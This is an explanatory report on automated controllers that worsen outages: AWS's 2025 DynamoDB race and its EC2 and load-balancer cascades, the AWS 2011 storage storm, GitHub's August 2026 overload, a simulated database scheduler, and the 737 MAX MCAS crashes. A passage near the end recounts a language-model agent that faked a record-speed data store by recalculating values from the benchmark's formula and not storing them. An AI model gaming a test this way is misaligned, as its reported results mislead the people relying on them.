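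This was a race, a fault that appears only when two programs finish in a particular order. New plans should have repaired the empty record within moments, but the Enactors could not apply them. Each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that engineers could go back to it. That plan was gone, so this step failed, and the whole update failed with it because the software made all the changes in an update or none of them. Unlike the retries in a retry storm, the failed updates did not add load or make the fault worse. The record stayed empty until someone put a valid one back.

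Speed still contributed to the outage. Howard said most plans dealt with added capacity or routine traffic shifts and could have taken hours without harm, and that the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had written fewer plans. The old plan was dangerous because the other Enactors had applied so many newer ones while the first Enactor was waiting. Backing off, a standard remedy for retry storms, made that wait longer.

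Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on a software engineering blog, notes that AWS had added the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an old plan in order to make the service more dependable. After the outage, engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that a program can search for dangerous sequences of events. They found that the race was not in the original design but had been introduced by later changes. A check of the design before launch would therefore have missed it, and a search for metastable faults that designers run only once would likewise miss any that later changes introduce.

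Engineers used a language model only after the outage, when they searched megabytes of logs with Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, for the sequence that led to the failure. Amazon Q pointed to an error that occurred more than a minute after the outage began. Howard said it had found an effect and not the cause, though this did narrow the search. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by a Cisco executive, presents the race as a preview of what AI agents may do when several of them manage the same equipment. Its example with AI agents is invented. The article also describes the two DynamoDB programs as working correctly, which goes too far because one acted on an outdated check and neither could recover from a missing plan.

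Automated alarms detected the failure, but engineers had to diagnose it. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the outage began, they had traced it to DynamoDB's DNS records. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken, so they restored some of those tools first. They had restored all the records by 2:25 AM, but some customers had to wait until 2:40 because their systems had stored the empty DNS answer.

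The engineers did not yet know exactly how the race worked, and it could have occurred in any region. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says they finished switching off the DNS automation worldwide at 12:38 UTC (5:38 AM Pacific time). They could do this because DynamoDB keeps running on its existing addresses, and AWS installs new capacity well before the service needs it. They had fixed the race by 22 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

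### Leases that expired faster than software could renew them

The repair of DynamoDB set off a second failure in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, called instances. EC2 uses a program called the DropletWorkflow Manager to control the physical machines that run the instances. The program holds a lease on each machine, a temporary record of that control, and must check in with the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. A machine without a lease keeps running its existing instances but can't accept new ones.

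These check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly ran out while the database was unreachable. When the database came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to set up leases across the whole region. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them. Each expired attempt added another to the queue, and soon the manager was making no progress.

AWS published no figures for the size of the queue, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80,000 machines need leases, the manager can process 500 attempts a second, and an attempt expires after one minute. The manager sets up 30,000 leases in the first minute. The other 50,000 attempts expire, and 50,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the manager doesn't discard expired attempts, it needs 100 seconds to get through them, and by then the new ones have expired too. From then on it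 stays busy but sets up no more leases. The 30,000 machines that did get leases soon need to renew them, and their requests go to the back of the same queue.

The manager in this example has enough capacity to set up all 80,000 leases in under three minutes if an engineer empties the queue and lets in only 30,000 attempts a minute.

The overload was metastable, since it sustained itself after the database had recovered. AWS called it "congestive collapse", a term that Isaacs and colleagues use for the worst metastable failures. In *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), Aleksey Charapko, one of the researchers behind the survey of 22 such failures, said he would not be surprised if metastable failure had played a part. He also warned that engineers cannot simply switch a cloud service back on, because all the waiting demand arrives at once and can bring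 it down again. The rush on the leases, for example, began when the database came back.

AWS does not say whether an alarm or an engineer first detected the overload. The engineers had no established procedure for it, and they moved cautiously to avoid causing more damage. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease.

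The lack of new instances also disrupted other automation, including that of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data. Redshift automatically replaces the machines in a customer's cluster if their credentials expire. During the outage it tried to replace machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones, and clusters waiting for a new machine could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 AM, but they did not finish restoring the affected clusters until 4:05 AM the next day, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

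### Health checks that removed working machines

With the leases restored, customers could start new instances, but another backlog kept many of those instances off the network. A program called Network Manager sends each new instance the settings it needs to communicate with other machines. It had hours of delayed changes to deliver, and by 6:21 AM it was falling behind. Engineers reduced its load, and delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 AM. The backlog had serious side effects, but nothing in AWS's account suggests that it sustained itself.

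The side effects appeared in the Network Load Balancer, a service that passes incoming traffic to customers' instances. A health checker regularly tests the service's own machines, called nodes, and the instances behind them, and takes any failing ones out of DNS. If it finds a problem with a whole availability zone, it can move traffic out of that zone, a form of failover.

The health checker began testing new instances before their network settings had arrived. A healthy instance could fail one test and pass the next, so the checker removed it from service and then put it back. This oscillation closely matches the claim about speed, because the tests came faster than the network could settle. The checker treated each result as a measure of the instance's health, but late network settings caused the failures.

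The constant changes gave the checker more work and slowed it down. The late checks triggered automatic failover, and the service started to withdraw capacity a whole zone at a time. Suppose an application runs in three zones and uses 60 per cent of its capacity in each. If it loses one zone, the other two run at 90 per cent and customers may notice nothing. If it loses two, the last zone receives 80 per cent more traffic than it can handle, even though most of the machines in the other two are healthy.

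In some places the automation also shut machines down. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused it to terminate instances used by Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand. EC2 still could not reliably supply replacements, so Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM. Like the gaming company's cluster manager, the automation removed capacity faster than it could be replaced.

Customers' connection errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. SiliconANGLE (2025), which gave no time zone, reported that AWS identified the cause of the network trouble at 8:43 AM. If that was Pacific time, the diagnosis took almost two hours from detection. At 9:36 AM engineers disabled the automatic failover. This let every healthy node and instance return to service and ended the extra connection errors. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM, shortly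 after EC2 recovered.

The engineers disabled failover an hour before Network Manager caught up, while the original cause was still present, so it is hard to say whether the oscillation would have stopped by itself. The extra load on the health checker could have kept the oscillation going even after the cause was gone, as in a metastable failure.

Switching off failover was risky because, for four and a half hours, a real failure in one zone would not have moved traffic elsewhere automatically. Load balancers have a milder, automatic version of what the engineers did. An AWS guide for customers describes a "fail open" setting, under which a load balancer with too few healthy machines ignores the test results and sends traffic to all its machines. By default, this happens only when no machine passes. That helps if every test fails at once, but it may never happen in an oscillation, where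 some machines pass each time. Customers can choose a higher threshold.

### How long each failure took to stop

| Failure | Type | First warning | What ended it | Time from start to that step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoDB's address | Race that left a stuck record | Automated alarms | Engineers restored the records | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| EC2's leases | Self-sustaining overload | Not reported | Engineers limited work and restarted machines | 1 hour 49 minutes, then 1 hour 14 minutes to recover |
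| Load balancers | Oscillation | Automated monitoring, after 1 hour 22 minutes | Engineers disabled failover | 4 hours 6 minutes |

People ended all three failures. In the two cases where AWS reports the first warning, it came from software, and most of the delay followed it. Engineers disabled failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after learning of the load-balancer problem, and they spent longer repairing DynamoDB's records than finding out what was wrong with them. A quicker diagnosis and repair tools that still worked would have helped more than noticing the trouble sooner. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) draws a similar lesson, that companies should build controls that engineers can operate by hand and train people to know when to use them.

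### What AWS planned to change

AWS's main change to the load balancers is a limit on how much capacity each one can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. The company did not say what the limit would be. In the three-zone example, a limit of one zone would keep the application running however many health checks failed. But if two zones really failed, the load balancer would keep sending some traffic to machines that could not respond.

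AWS's *Zonal shift for your Network Load Balancer* already tells customers to check their current capacity before manually moving traffic out of a zone, because they will lose the use of the machines there. The new limit would add a rough form of the same precaution to automatic shifts.

Surfing Complexity warns that the limit on removals is itself more automation. The blog argues that each such addition removes a familiar kind of failure but makes the system harder to understand, which leads to failures that are rarer but sometimes much worse. The DynamoDB race supports this argument. Still, the limit seems safer than most additions because it works without a correct diagnosis. It would reduce the damage from late network settings, a bug in the health checker or a cause that nobody has thought of yet.

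AWS promised to fix the DynamoDB race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. Howard also said the team was still considering sending routine DNS changes through a slow lane and keeping a fast one for emergencies. Engineers would seldom use the emergency lane, though, and might find it broken when they needed it.

For EC2, AWS said it would add tests of how the lease manager recovers to its existing large-scale tests. It also planned to make the systems that deliver network settings adjust how fast they accept work based on the length of the queue. This would automate part of what the engineers did by hand that morning, when they held back new work so that the old work could finish.

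### The storage storm of April 2011

AWS had a self-sustaining overload of this kind 14 years earlier, in the storage outage that Qian and colleagues used as an example. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) explains how it happened. The storage service stores customers' data in volumes, which act like hard disks. If a server loses contact with the server that holds the second copy of its data, it assumes that server has failed and searches for space to make a new copy. The search normally takes milliseconds. Customers can't use the volume until the system has determined which copy is the main one.

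At 12:47 AM on 21 April 2011, a mistake during a network upgrade sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small, and many storage servers lost contact with one another at once. When AWS reversed the mistake, those servers all started looking for free space, which soon ran out. Servers that found none kept searching with too little pause between attempts. About 13 per cent of the volumes in the affected availability zone were stuck. The searching also exposed a timing bug that crashed more servers. Over the following hours, those crashes left another 5 per cent of the volumes stuck, while some of the earlier ones recovered.

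It made sense for each server to try to keep a safe second copy of its data, but by all trying at once, the servers made many volumes unavailable. AWS later said that after a large interruption its servers would focus on reconnecting to their old copies, which suggests that many of the searches had been unnecessary.

The engineers first tried to stop the damage from spreading. The storm had tied up the control system that handles storage requests for the whole region, so at 2:40 AM they blocked requests for new volumes in the affected zone. The rest of the region recovered within ten minutes, but the servers kept searching, and by 5:30 AM the control system was tied up again. At 8:20 AM the engineers began cutting all communication between it and the damaged cluster. This protected the other zones but did not stop the searching inside the cluster.

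At 11:30 AM, almost 11 hours after the mistake, engineers found a way to stop the servers from requesting space from one another without blocking other necessary messages. No more volumes became stuck after that. Huang and colleagues list the outage as a metastable failure sustained by retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that engineers have repeatedly had to restart a system or cut its communications to stop such a failure, and this outage fits that pattern.

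Stopping the search did not add any space, so AWS staff had to move spare servers from elsewhere in the region and install them in the cluster. The block then slowed this work, because the old servers could not easily communicate with the new ones. The engineers had to relax it carefully to avoid setting off another storm, and they did not start adding large amounts of capacity until about 2 AM on 22 April. By 12:30 PM that day, AWS had restored all but about 2.2 per cent of the zone's volumes. It could never fully recover 0.07 per cent of the volumes.

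AWS promised more spare capacity, longer pauses between searches and a fix for the bug that crashed the servers. It also found that its alarms were not specific enough, so engineers had at first overlooked a separate fault, hidden among the general errors, that prevented many customers from starting instances in other zones. In 2025, the DynamoDB team had an alarm that identified the cause, but hundreds of others were going off around it. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard advises engineers who want to add another alarm after an incident to think first about how they would find that alarm during a much larger incident.

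## Controllers that watched the wrong number: GitHub in August 2026 and a simulated database

An agent can also let a fault grow by doing nothing, if the number it monitors stays normal while the system fails. This happened on 17 August 2026 at GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) describes an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. At its worst, about 20 per cent of requests to the website and its programming interface failed, as did about half of some kinds of download.

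The trouble began when traffic to a data centre in the central United States reached a new peak. Each copy of the affected service ran beside a sidecar, a helper process that handles its network traffic. The sidecar had its own limit on simultaneous requests, and one sidecar reached it. The autoscaler, a program that adds copies of a service as demand grows, failed to add capacity because its policy measured the load on the main service but did not account for the sidecar's limit.

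The overload spread until four load balancers reached their own limits. Login and identity checks depended on the same path, so the failure affected many services at once. The programs followed fixed rules, so this is another case of conventional automation.

### How the number stayed normal

GitHub did not publish the policy's settings, but an invented example shows how such a policy can fail. Suppose a service has ten copies, and each copy's sidecar lets in 100 requests at a time. A request takes 0.2 seconds, so one copy can handle at most 100 / 0.2 = 500 requests a second. At that rate its processor use is only 50 per cent, but the policy doesn't add copies until processor use passes 70 per cent.

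| Requests arriving per second | Time per request | Requests let through per second | Processor use | Copies added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.2 seconds | 4,000 | 40% | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.2 seconds | 5,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.4 seconds | 2,500 | 25% | 0 |

In the second row, the sidecars hold back 3,000 requests every second. Processor use can't rise above 50 per cent, so the policy would add no copies even if traffic doubled again. In the third row, a system that the service depends on has slowed down, so each request occupies its place for twice as long and processor use halves. A policy that also removes idle copies might start removing them, although the service needs at least 16 copies even when requests take only 0.2 seconds.

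In *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, describes a similar problem at Slack in 2021. A service can run out of threads, which each handle one request, while those threads wait for slow answers from elsewhere. Its processors then look idle, so Slack added a rule that scales the service by the number of threads. Hochstein finds such gaps unsurprising because each service behaves differently under load and needs its own policy, but the team that owns it rarely specialises in autoscaling. Only a load test can really check the policy.

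An autoscaler that watches the right number may still add capacity too late. Metadata's *Towards Designing an Execution Control System with Metastability Resilience* (2026), a blog post about databases, points out that adding capacity takes minutes while an overload develops in seconds. An autoscaler that watched the sidecar might also have needed load shedding to get through a sudden peak.

### Retries that outlasted the network fault

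Retries made the outage worse in two places. GitHub's gateway, which receives incoming requests, retried failed ones so readily that it overloaded internal load balancers. Slow replies from one internal address also triggered a hidden bug in the code editor Visual Studio Code. The editor requests a temporary access token before it can use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and the bug meant that one failed token request could lead to many more.

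Requests to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Ordinary code in the editor, rather than Copilot's AI, produced this retry storm. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, a service whose clients can multiply its traffic tenfold is safe against every shock only if its normal traffic uses less than a tenth of its capacity.

Engineers moved some of the failing traffic to a second region, Northern Virginia. GitHub reports that this traffic "was served successfully" there, but that engineers also had to end a retry storm in that region. The second region therefore became overloaded but could still serve requests. GitHub does not say how much the move contributed to the storm.

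In the first region, the engineers paused the load-balancing software on all four saturated nodes at the same time, and most services recovered immediately. GitHub doesn't explain why removing four load balancers helped, but the pause probably cleared connections stuck on those nodes and sent new ones elsewhere. Pausing the nodes one by one might have pushed each node's traffic onto the others. Removing machines had made Amazon's load-balancer failure worse, but those machines were healthy.

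Most services were back by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the outage began. The token service took almost four and a half hours longer. Engineers reduced the gateway's retries and told the load balancers to refuse token requests, then let the traffic back in gradually. Refusing a request takes little work, and it probably also spared clients the slow replies that had triggered the bug. The long delay fits a metastable failure, because the retries kept the token service overloaded after the network fault had ended.

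As in Amazon's outage, people made the repair after software warned them of the problem. *GitHub availability report: August 2026* says automated monitoring detected the errors and engineers traced them to the load balancers. The engineers could not update everyone's code editor during an outage, so they had to stop the retries at GitHub's end. They changed the gateway's behaviour through a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review, but pull requests were among the services failing at the time. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) raises the question of whether this slowed the repair, which GitHub's reports do not answer. It also notes that GitHub's public updates kept alternating between saying the problem had been identified and reporting more failures.

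### One wrong setting or several parts together

Hochstein warns against blaming the outage on the autoscaling policy, citing what the safety researcher David Woods calls the "component substitution fallacy", the belief that finding and replacing faulty parts is the way to make a system reliable. Hochstein argues that if faulty parts were enough to bring a system down, it would be down already. In this outage, the policy interacted with changing traffic, the sidecar's limit, two kinds of retry, the load balancers and the login path they shared.

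GitHub's account supports the objection. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Vladimir Fedorov, the chief technology officer, writes that no change to code or configuration caused the outage. The unsuitable policy must therefore have been in place already, and it did no comparable harm until traffic reached a new peak. The retry bug was also already present and would be triggered by a slow reply. A better policy might have prevented this outage, but the bug would have remained and could have contributed to a later one.

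GitHub's two other overloads that month began differently. On 6 August a routine software update briefly reduced the capacity of GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for programmers, and overloaded its sidecars. During the recovery, the machines that run these jobs received cancelled ones and kept retrying them instead of taking valid work, so the backlog reinforced itself. Anyone who measured only how busy those machines were might have thought they were working well.

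On 26 August a burst of events overloaded a database. Switching to a standby copy helped only partly, so engineers limited the incoming work by hand. Their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database fully, and they then had to let more work through slowly as it recovered. GitHub plans to add an automatic circuit breaker, a program that limits work when the database shows early signs of strain.

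The company is correcting its autoscaling policies, limiting how often its services may retry, and varying how long they wait for an answer. The last two changes apply whichever part fails first, so they partly answer Hochstein's objection. Hochstein would still like companies to put more effort into getting better at handling new kinds of outage and less into preventing the last one. The database failure nine days later supports that view, since fixing the autoscaler would not have prevented it.

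### Two queues that compete for one processor

Public outage reports rarely give enough detail to follow each controller from moment to moment, but a simulation can record every step. *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems* (Charapko, Demirbas and Vig, 2026) uses a simulator called MESSI to study how a database divides its processor time. MESSI tracks individual pieces of work through a model of queues, processors and the rules that connect them.

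The simulated database has a scheduler that hands out tickets. Each ticket lets a task use one worker thread. Short tasks, which users expect to finish in milliseconds, wait in a high-priority queue, and long tasks wait in another. Each queue has a controller that tries slightly more or fewer tickets and keeps whichever number improves its own results.

Either controller would be reasonable alone, but together they can cause each other to keep adding tickets. The long queue's controller adds tickets to get more done, so more long tasks run at once and take processor time from the short ones. The short queue's controller then adds tickets to make up for the loss. Both keep adding tickets until they reach their fixed limits. In the terms of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this looks like a closed chain with two links, since each controller's action can destabilise the other.

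Each controller relies on the ticket rate, which is how often tasks pick up tickets. In a post of the same name on the blog Metadata, Demirbas explains that this rate stops predicting progress under overload. A task can take a ticket, work for a millisecond, give the ticket back and rejoin the queue, so the ticket rate looks healthy while the database finishes very little.

A processor can issue tickets at the same rate whether it finishes many tasks or none. Suppose one processor gives each task a turn of one millisecond, so it issues 1,000 tickets a second however many tasks share it. Two hundred tasks arrive together, each needing 100 turns, and their clients give up after 12 seconds. If all the tasks take turns, each has had only 60 turns when its client gives up, and none has finished. If the processor works on only 50 tasks at a time, it finishes 100 of them within ten seconds.

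The simulated database is a clearer example of a harmful local goal than GitHub's autoscaler, because its controllers create the overload by trying to improve their own numbers. GitHub's autoscaler watched a number that left out the part that was full, and it failed to act.

### When turning work away delays recovery

The second finding is about admission control, a form of load shedding that turns some requests away before they reach the scheduler. Adding it therefore seems like a sensible extra protection.

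In one simulation, the workload jumps at five seconds. The scheduler could have handled the jump after briefly adjusting its tickets, but admission control reacts immediately to the rising delays and starts rejecting both short and long tasks. The scheduler no longer gets the signal it needs to move tickets between the queues, so it never adjusts them. The database completes fewer short tasks than it would have with the scheduler alone, and this continues until the workload falls.

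The two controllers respond to the same overload at different speeds. The faster one changes the conditions before the slower one finishes correcting them, which fits the claim that an agent's speed matters relative to the settling time. This is not strictly a metastable failure, because the trouble ends when the extra load does, but until then the database performs badly under a load it could have handled.

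Admission control may still be necessary when the load exceeds what the scheduler can handle. The simulation is evidence against rejecting all kinds of work equally and against reacting before the scheduler has time to adjust. An admission controller that waited a moment, or rejected long tasks first, might avoid the conflict, though waiting would leave the database less protected against a much larger surge.

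### What a simulation can establish

Like the simulation of the gaming company's cluster, MESSI can show that a set of rules is enough to produce a failure. It repeats runs exactly, so an engineer who finds a harmful sequence can replay it against another design to see whether that design also fails. This is hard to do with live tests on a real database, which may show throughput collapsing but not why. The tools that would record the cause can also change the timing that led to the collapse.

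A simulation can't show how often the failure happens in practice, or that a real database has the same rules and delays as the model. Charapko and colleagues propose to test the simulator's predictions by replaying harmful workloads on working databases such as MongoDB. Their two findings come from the simulator, before any such test.

The simulated ticket controllers have a real counterpart in MongoDB, which has adjusted tickets automatically by default since version 7.0, according to Percona's *Customizing the New MongoDB Concurrency Algorithm*. Percona also reports cases in which the number of tickets stayed too low. An entry in MongoDB's issue tracker describes how this can happen. The controller checks throughput every 200 milliseconds. If queries take more than a second, an extra ticket produces no visible gain between checks, so the controller never adds more, even though the queries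 are making progress. This error is the opposite of the one in the simulation, but the cause is similar, because the controller relies on a number that does not reflect the work being done.

MongoDB's design only partly matches the simulated one. *Allow throughput probing to work with de-prioritization* records a change, first included in a test release of version 8.3, that lets the automatic adjustment run alongside priority queues. This brings the designs closer, but it does not mean that two queues now compete for tickets as they do in the simulation.

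There is better evidence that real databases can get stuck in overload at all. Brooker had built a simulator but still heard engineers doubt that such failures happened in proven software, so in *Animations for System Builders*, Brooker (2026) recorded them in real programs. One was Postgres, a widely used database, running on a single small virtual machine. It easily handled 20 queries a second while its data stayed in memory. During a surge, the running queries took up 12 megabytes each and pushed the data out. Queries then had to read from disk and took longer to finish, so more of them ran at once and held memory.

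Brooker also overloaded etcd, a program that many large systems use to store their settings. Its overloaded machines appeared unavailable, and the applications using it retried their requests. These tests show that metastable failures can occur in mature software, though Brooker provoked them deliberately. They do not test MESSI's findings about tickets and admission control.

### AI agents as a source of load

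All the loops described so far can occur without AI. Charapko and colleagues argue that language-model agents will make them worse, because the agents use databases differently from people and ordinary programs. When a query fails, a conventional client usually resends it, and the database may be able to recognise the repeat. A language-model agent may rewrite the query, replace it with a more expensive one or split the work among several other agents. These look like new and unrelated requests to the database.

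Agents may also hold resources while waiting for a language model to respond. Charapko and colleagues describe the holding time as the query time plus the model's response time for each step inside the transaction. If the query takes two milliseconds and the agent calls a model five times, at two seconds per call, the agent holds its ticket for about ten seconds. A pool of 100 tickets could serve 50,000 two-millisecond transactions a second, but only about ten a second if each transaction holds its ticket for ten seconds.

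The scheduler may then misclassify the task as well. Some designs move a task to the long queue once it has been open for a set time, such as ten milliseconds. Elapsed time usually reflects how much work a task involves, but this task has spent almost all of it waiting. If the database rejects long tasks to save capacity, it will save very little by rejecting this one, and the agent may respond with a heavier query.

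This argument concerns how agents could behave, which the simulations behind the two findings do not measure. Charapko and colleagues propose a simulated agent that retries at first, then sends heavier queries, then sends many at once as its requests keep failing. They would set its parameters by observing real language-model agents. Until someone does that, researchers cannot use the simulator to estimate how much worse agents make an overload.

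The most striking figures in their argument come from a single sentence in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that on Neon, a database service, agents created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. A branch is a separate version of a database for trying out changes, and a rollback undoes changes. The sentence gives no time period or method, and it is unclear whether the figures compare totals or the average agent with the average person.

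That difference matters because agents had already created over 80 per cent of Neon's databases, at least four times as many as people had, according to Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025). If the figure of 20 compares totals, agents may have made only about five times as many branches per database as people did. Databricks, which bought Neon, promotes cheap branches as a way for agents to experiment safely. A high number of branches may therefore show that customers are using the product as intended, and it isn't evidence of retries or overload.

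Other researchers expect the load to grow much further. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026) predicts that future agents will create thousands of branches, but says that many current ones still work through branches one at a time, much as people do. The same researchers built *BranchBench* (2026), a set of test workloads, and concluded that databases can't yet cope with the larger numbers.

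Liu and colleagues' experiments give firmer evidence about why agents send so many queries. Allowing more attempts raised the success rate on database questions by 14 to 70 per cent, so repetition helps the agent do its task. When the researchers generated 50 attempts at each question, often less than 10 to 20 per cent of the work was distinct, so a database could save effort by sharing results between attempts. In another experiment, hints about where to find the relevant data cut the average number of queries per task from 12.7 to 10.4. These results do concern AI agents, but the experiments tested older models on set tasks and did not overload a working service.

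GitHub's experience suggests that the extra load is already reaching live services. In its May 2026 availability report, GitHub attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic programming. Monthly commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by the time of the August outage. GitHub does not say how much of the peak on 17 August came from agents, and Fedorov accepts that the company should have added capacity sooner.

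A language-model agent can also score well on a measure without doing the work it is meant to measure. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) recounts a talk in which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an agent that had to build the fastest possible data store. One of its designs was six times faster than any before it. The standard speed test calculated each value from its key by a fixed formula, so the agent's program had stopped storing values and recalculated them on request. This is a single anecdote, and it happened during development, not on a live service. The speed test could not distinguish the program from a working data store. Saving a value that did not follow the formula and asking for it back would have exposed the problem at once.

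## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots against a system that kept repeating its correction

A false reading can also make a controller overcorrect. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights the sensor was wrong, and the program kept pushing the nose down. Both planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

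MCAS followed fixed rules, so the accidents are evidence about conventional automation rather than AI agents. The flight recorders logged both MCAS's actions and the pilots' responses, leaving an unusually detailed record of people trying to stop a feedback loop. The day before the crash in Indonesia, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed it safely.

### How one false reading led to repeated corrections

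The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. Near a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to restore the normal feel. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, airliners do not normally fly in the conditions that call for MCAS. The system works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

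The aircraft has two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the timing of MCAS's activations. At low speed, one activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But using those switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after a pilot released them, MCAS activated again.

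Boeing assumed that pilots would fully rebalance the aircraft after each activation. If they corrected only partly, the next activation started from where they had left the stabiliser and moved it further nose-down. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total movement.

Undoing an activation also took longer than the activation itself. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at the slower of two speeds, while MCAS used the faster one. The captain of the first aircraft to crash once recovered 1.6 units in eight seconds (a unit is about one degree). At that rate, undoing a full activation would take more than 12 seconds. The gaming company's cluster manager could similarly remove servers faster than it could add them.

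KNKT describes three ways a crew could break the loop. They could stop using the electric trim switches, so that MCAS never reset, and hold the nose up by force. They could trim the aircraft fully after every MCAS activation. Or they could use the cut-out switches next to the thrust levers, which remove power from the trim motor, and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

A pilot's natural reaction to a falling nose is to pull back on the control column, but this did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back prevented the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing designed the MAX to disable that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot pulls back.

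The sensor gave a false reading throughout each flight, and MCAS did nothing to sustain that reading, so the loop was not a metastable failure in the strict sense, which continues after its original cause is gone. A longer pause between activations would have given the pilots more time but would not have ended the loop, because the false angle stayed above the threshold however the aircraft responded. The accidents are better evidence for the claim about local goals, since MCAS was reducing an angle that was dangerously high only in its sensor's readings.

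### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker came on and stayed on for about 96 minutes. This device vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain compared the cockpit displays, decided his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

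When the captain looked down to get the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose and trim again, then noticed that the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. When this had happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

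The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency in which the stabiliser moves without a pilot's command, and used the cut-out switches. KNKT calculates that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. A few minutes later the captain restored power, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once, which confirmed the diagnosis. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

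According to KNKT, the captain decided to use the cut-out switches. The off-duty pilot noticed the dive while the captain was looking elsewhere. Later the off-duty pilot asked whether they should turn back, helped to monitor the flight path and the radio, and made sure that the crew skipped no checklist items. It also helped that the captain had given up the controls, which left him free to watch the trim, and that an engineer had told him about the new sensor before take-off.

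Little of what the crew had learned reached the next crew. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the conflicting speed and altitude displays and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cut-out switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the left-hand lines that measure air pressure and released the aircraft. The captain also filed a safety report that mentioned trim running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

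### Lion Air 610: twenty-one corrections

On the morning of 29 October, the stick shaker came on again at take-off. About two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which happened to disable MCAS for almost three minutes. This stopped the loop, but there is no sign that the crew knew why. The crew later retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed as soon as they were up.

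Over the next five minutes, KNKT's log lists 21 activations, about one every 16 seconds. The crew responded to each with nose-up trim, and the captain made every correction that the log attributes to a specific pilot. These corrections kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the captain controlled the aircraft's altitude.

Meanwhile the first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One step required the aircraft to be trimmed and steady, but the system's repeated activations prevented this. The checklist treated an airspeed display as unreliable if it was wrong by more than 20 knots, but the two pilots' displays differed by only about 15.

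The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how often he had needed to trim. KNKT could not establish why. The captain may not have realised how much he was doing, may have been too busy to explain, or may have expected the first officer to see the need for himself. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Nose-down movement by MCAS | First officer's nose-up trim in reply | Stabiliser position |
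| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 units |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units, before the reply |

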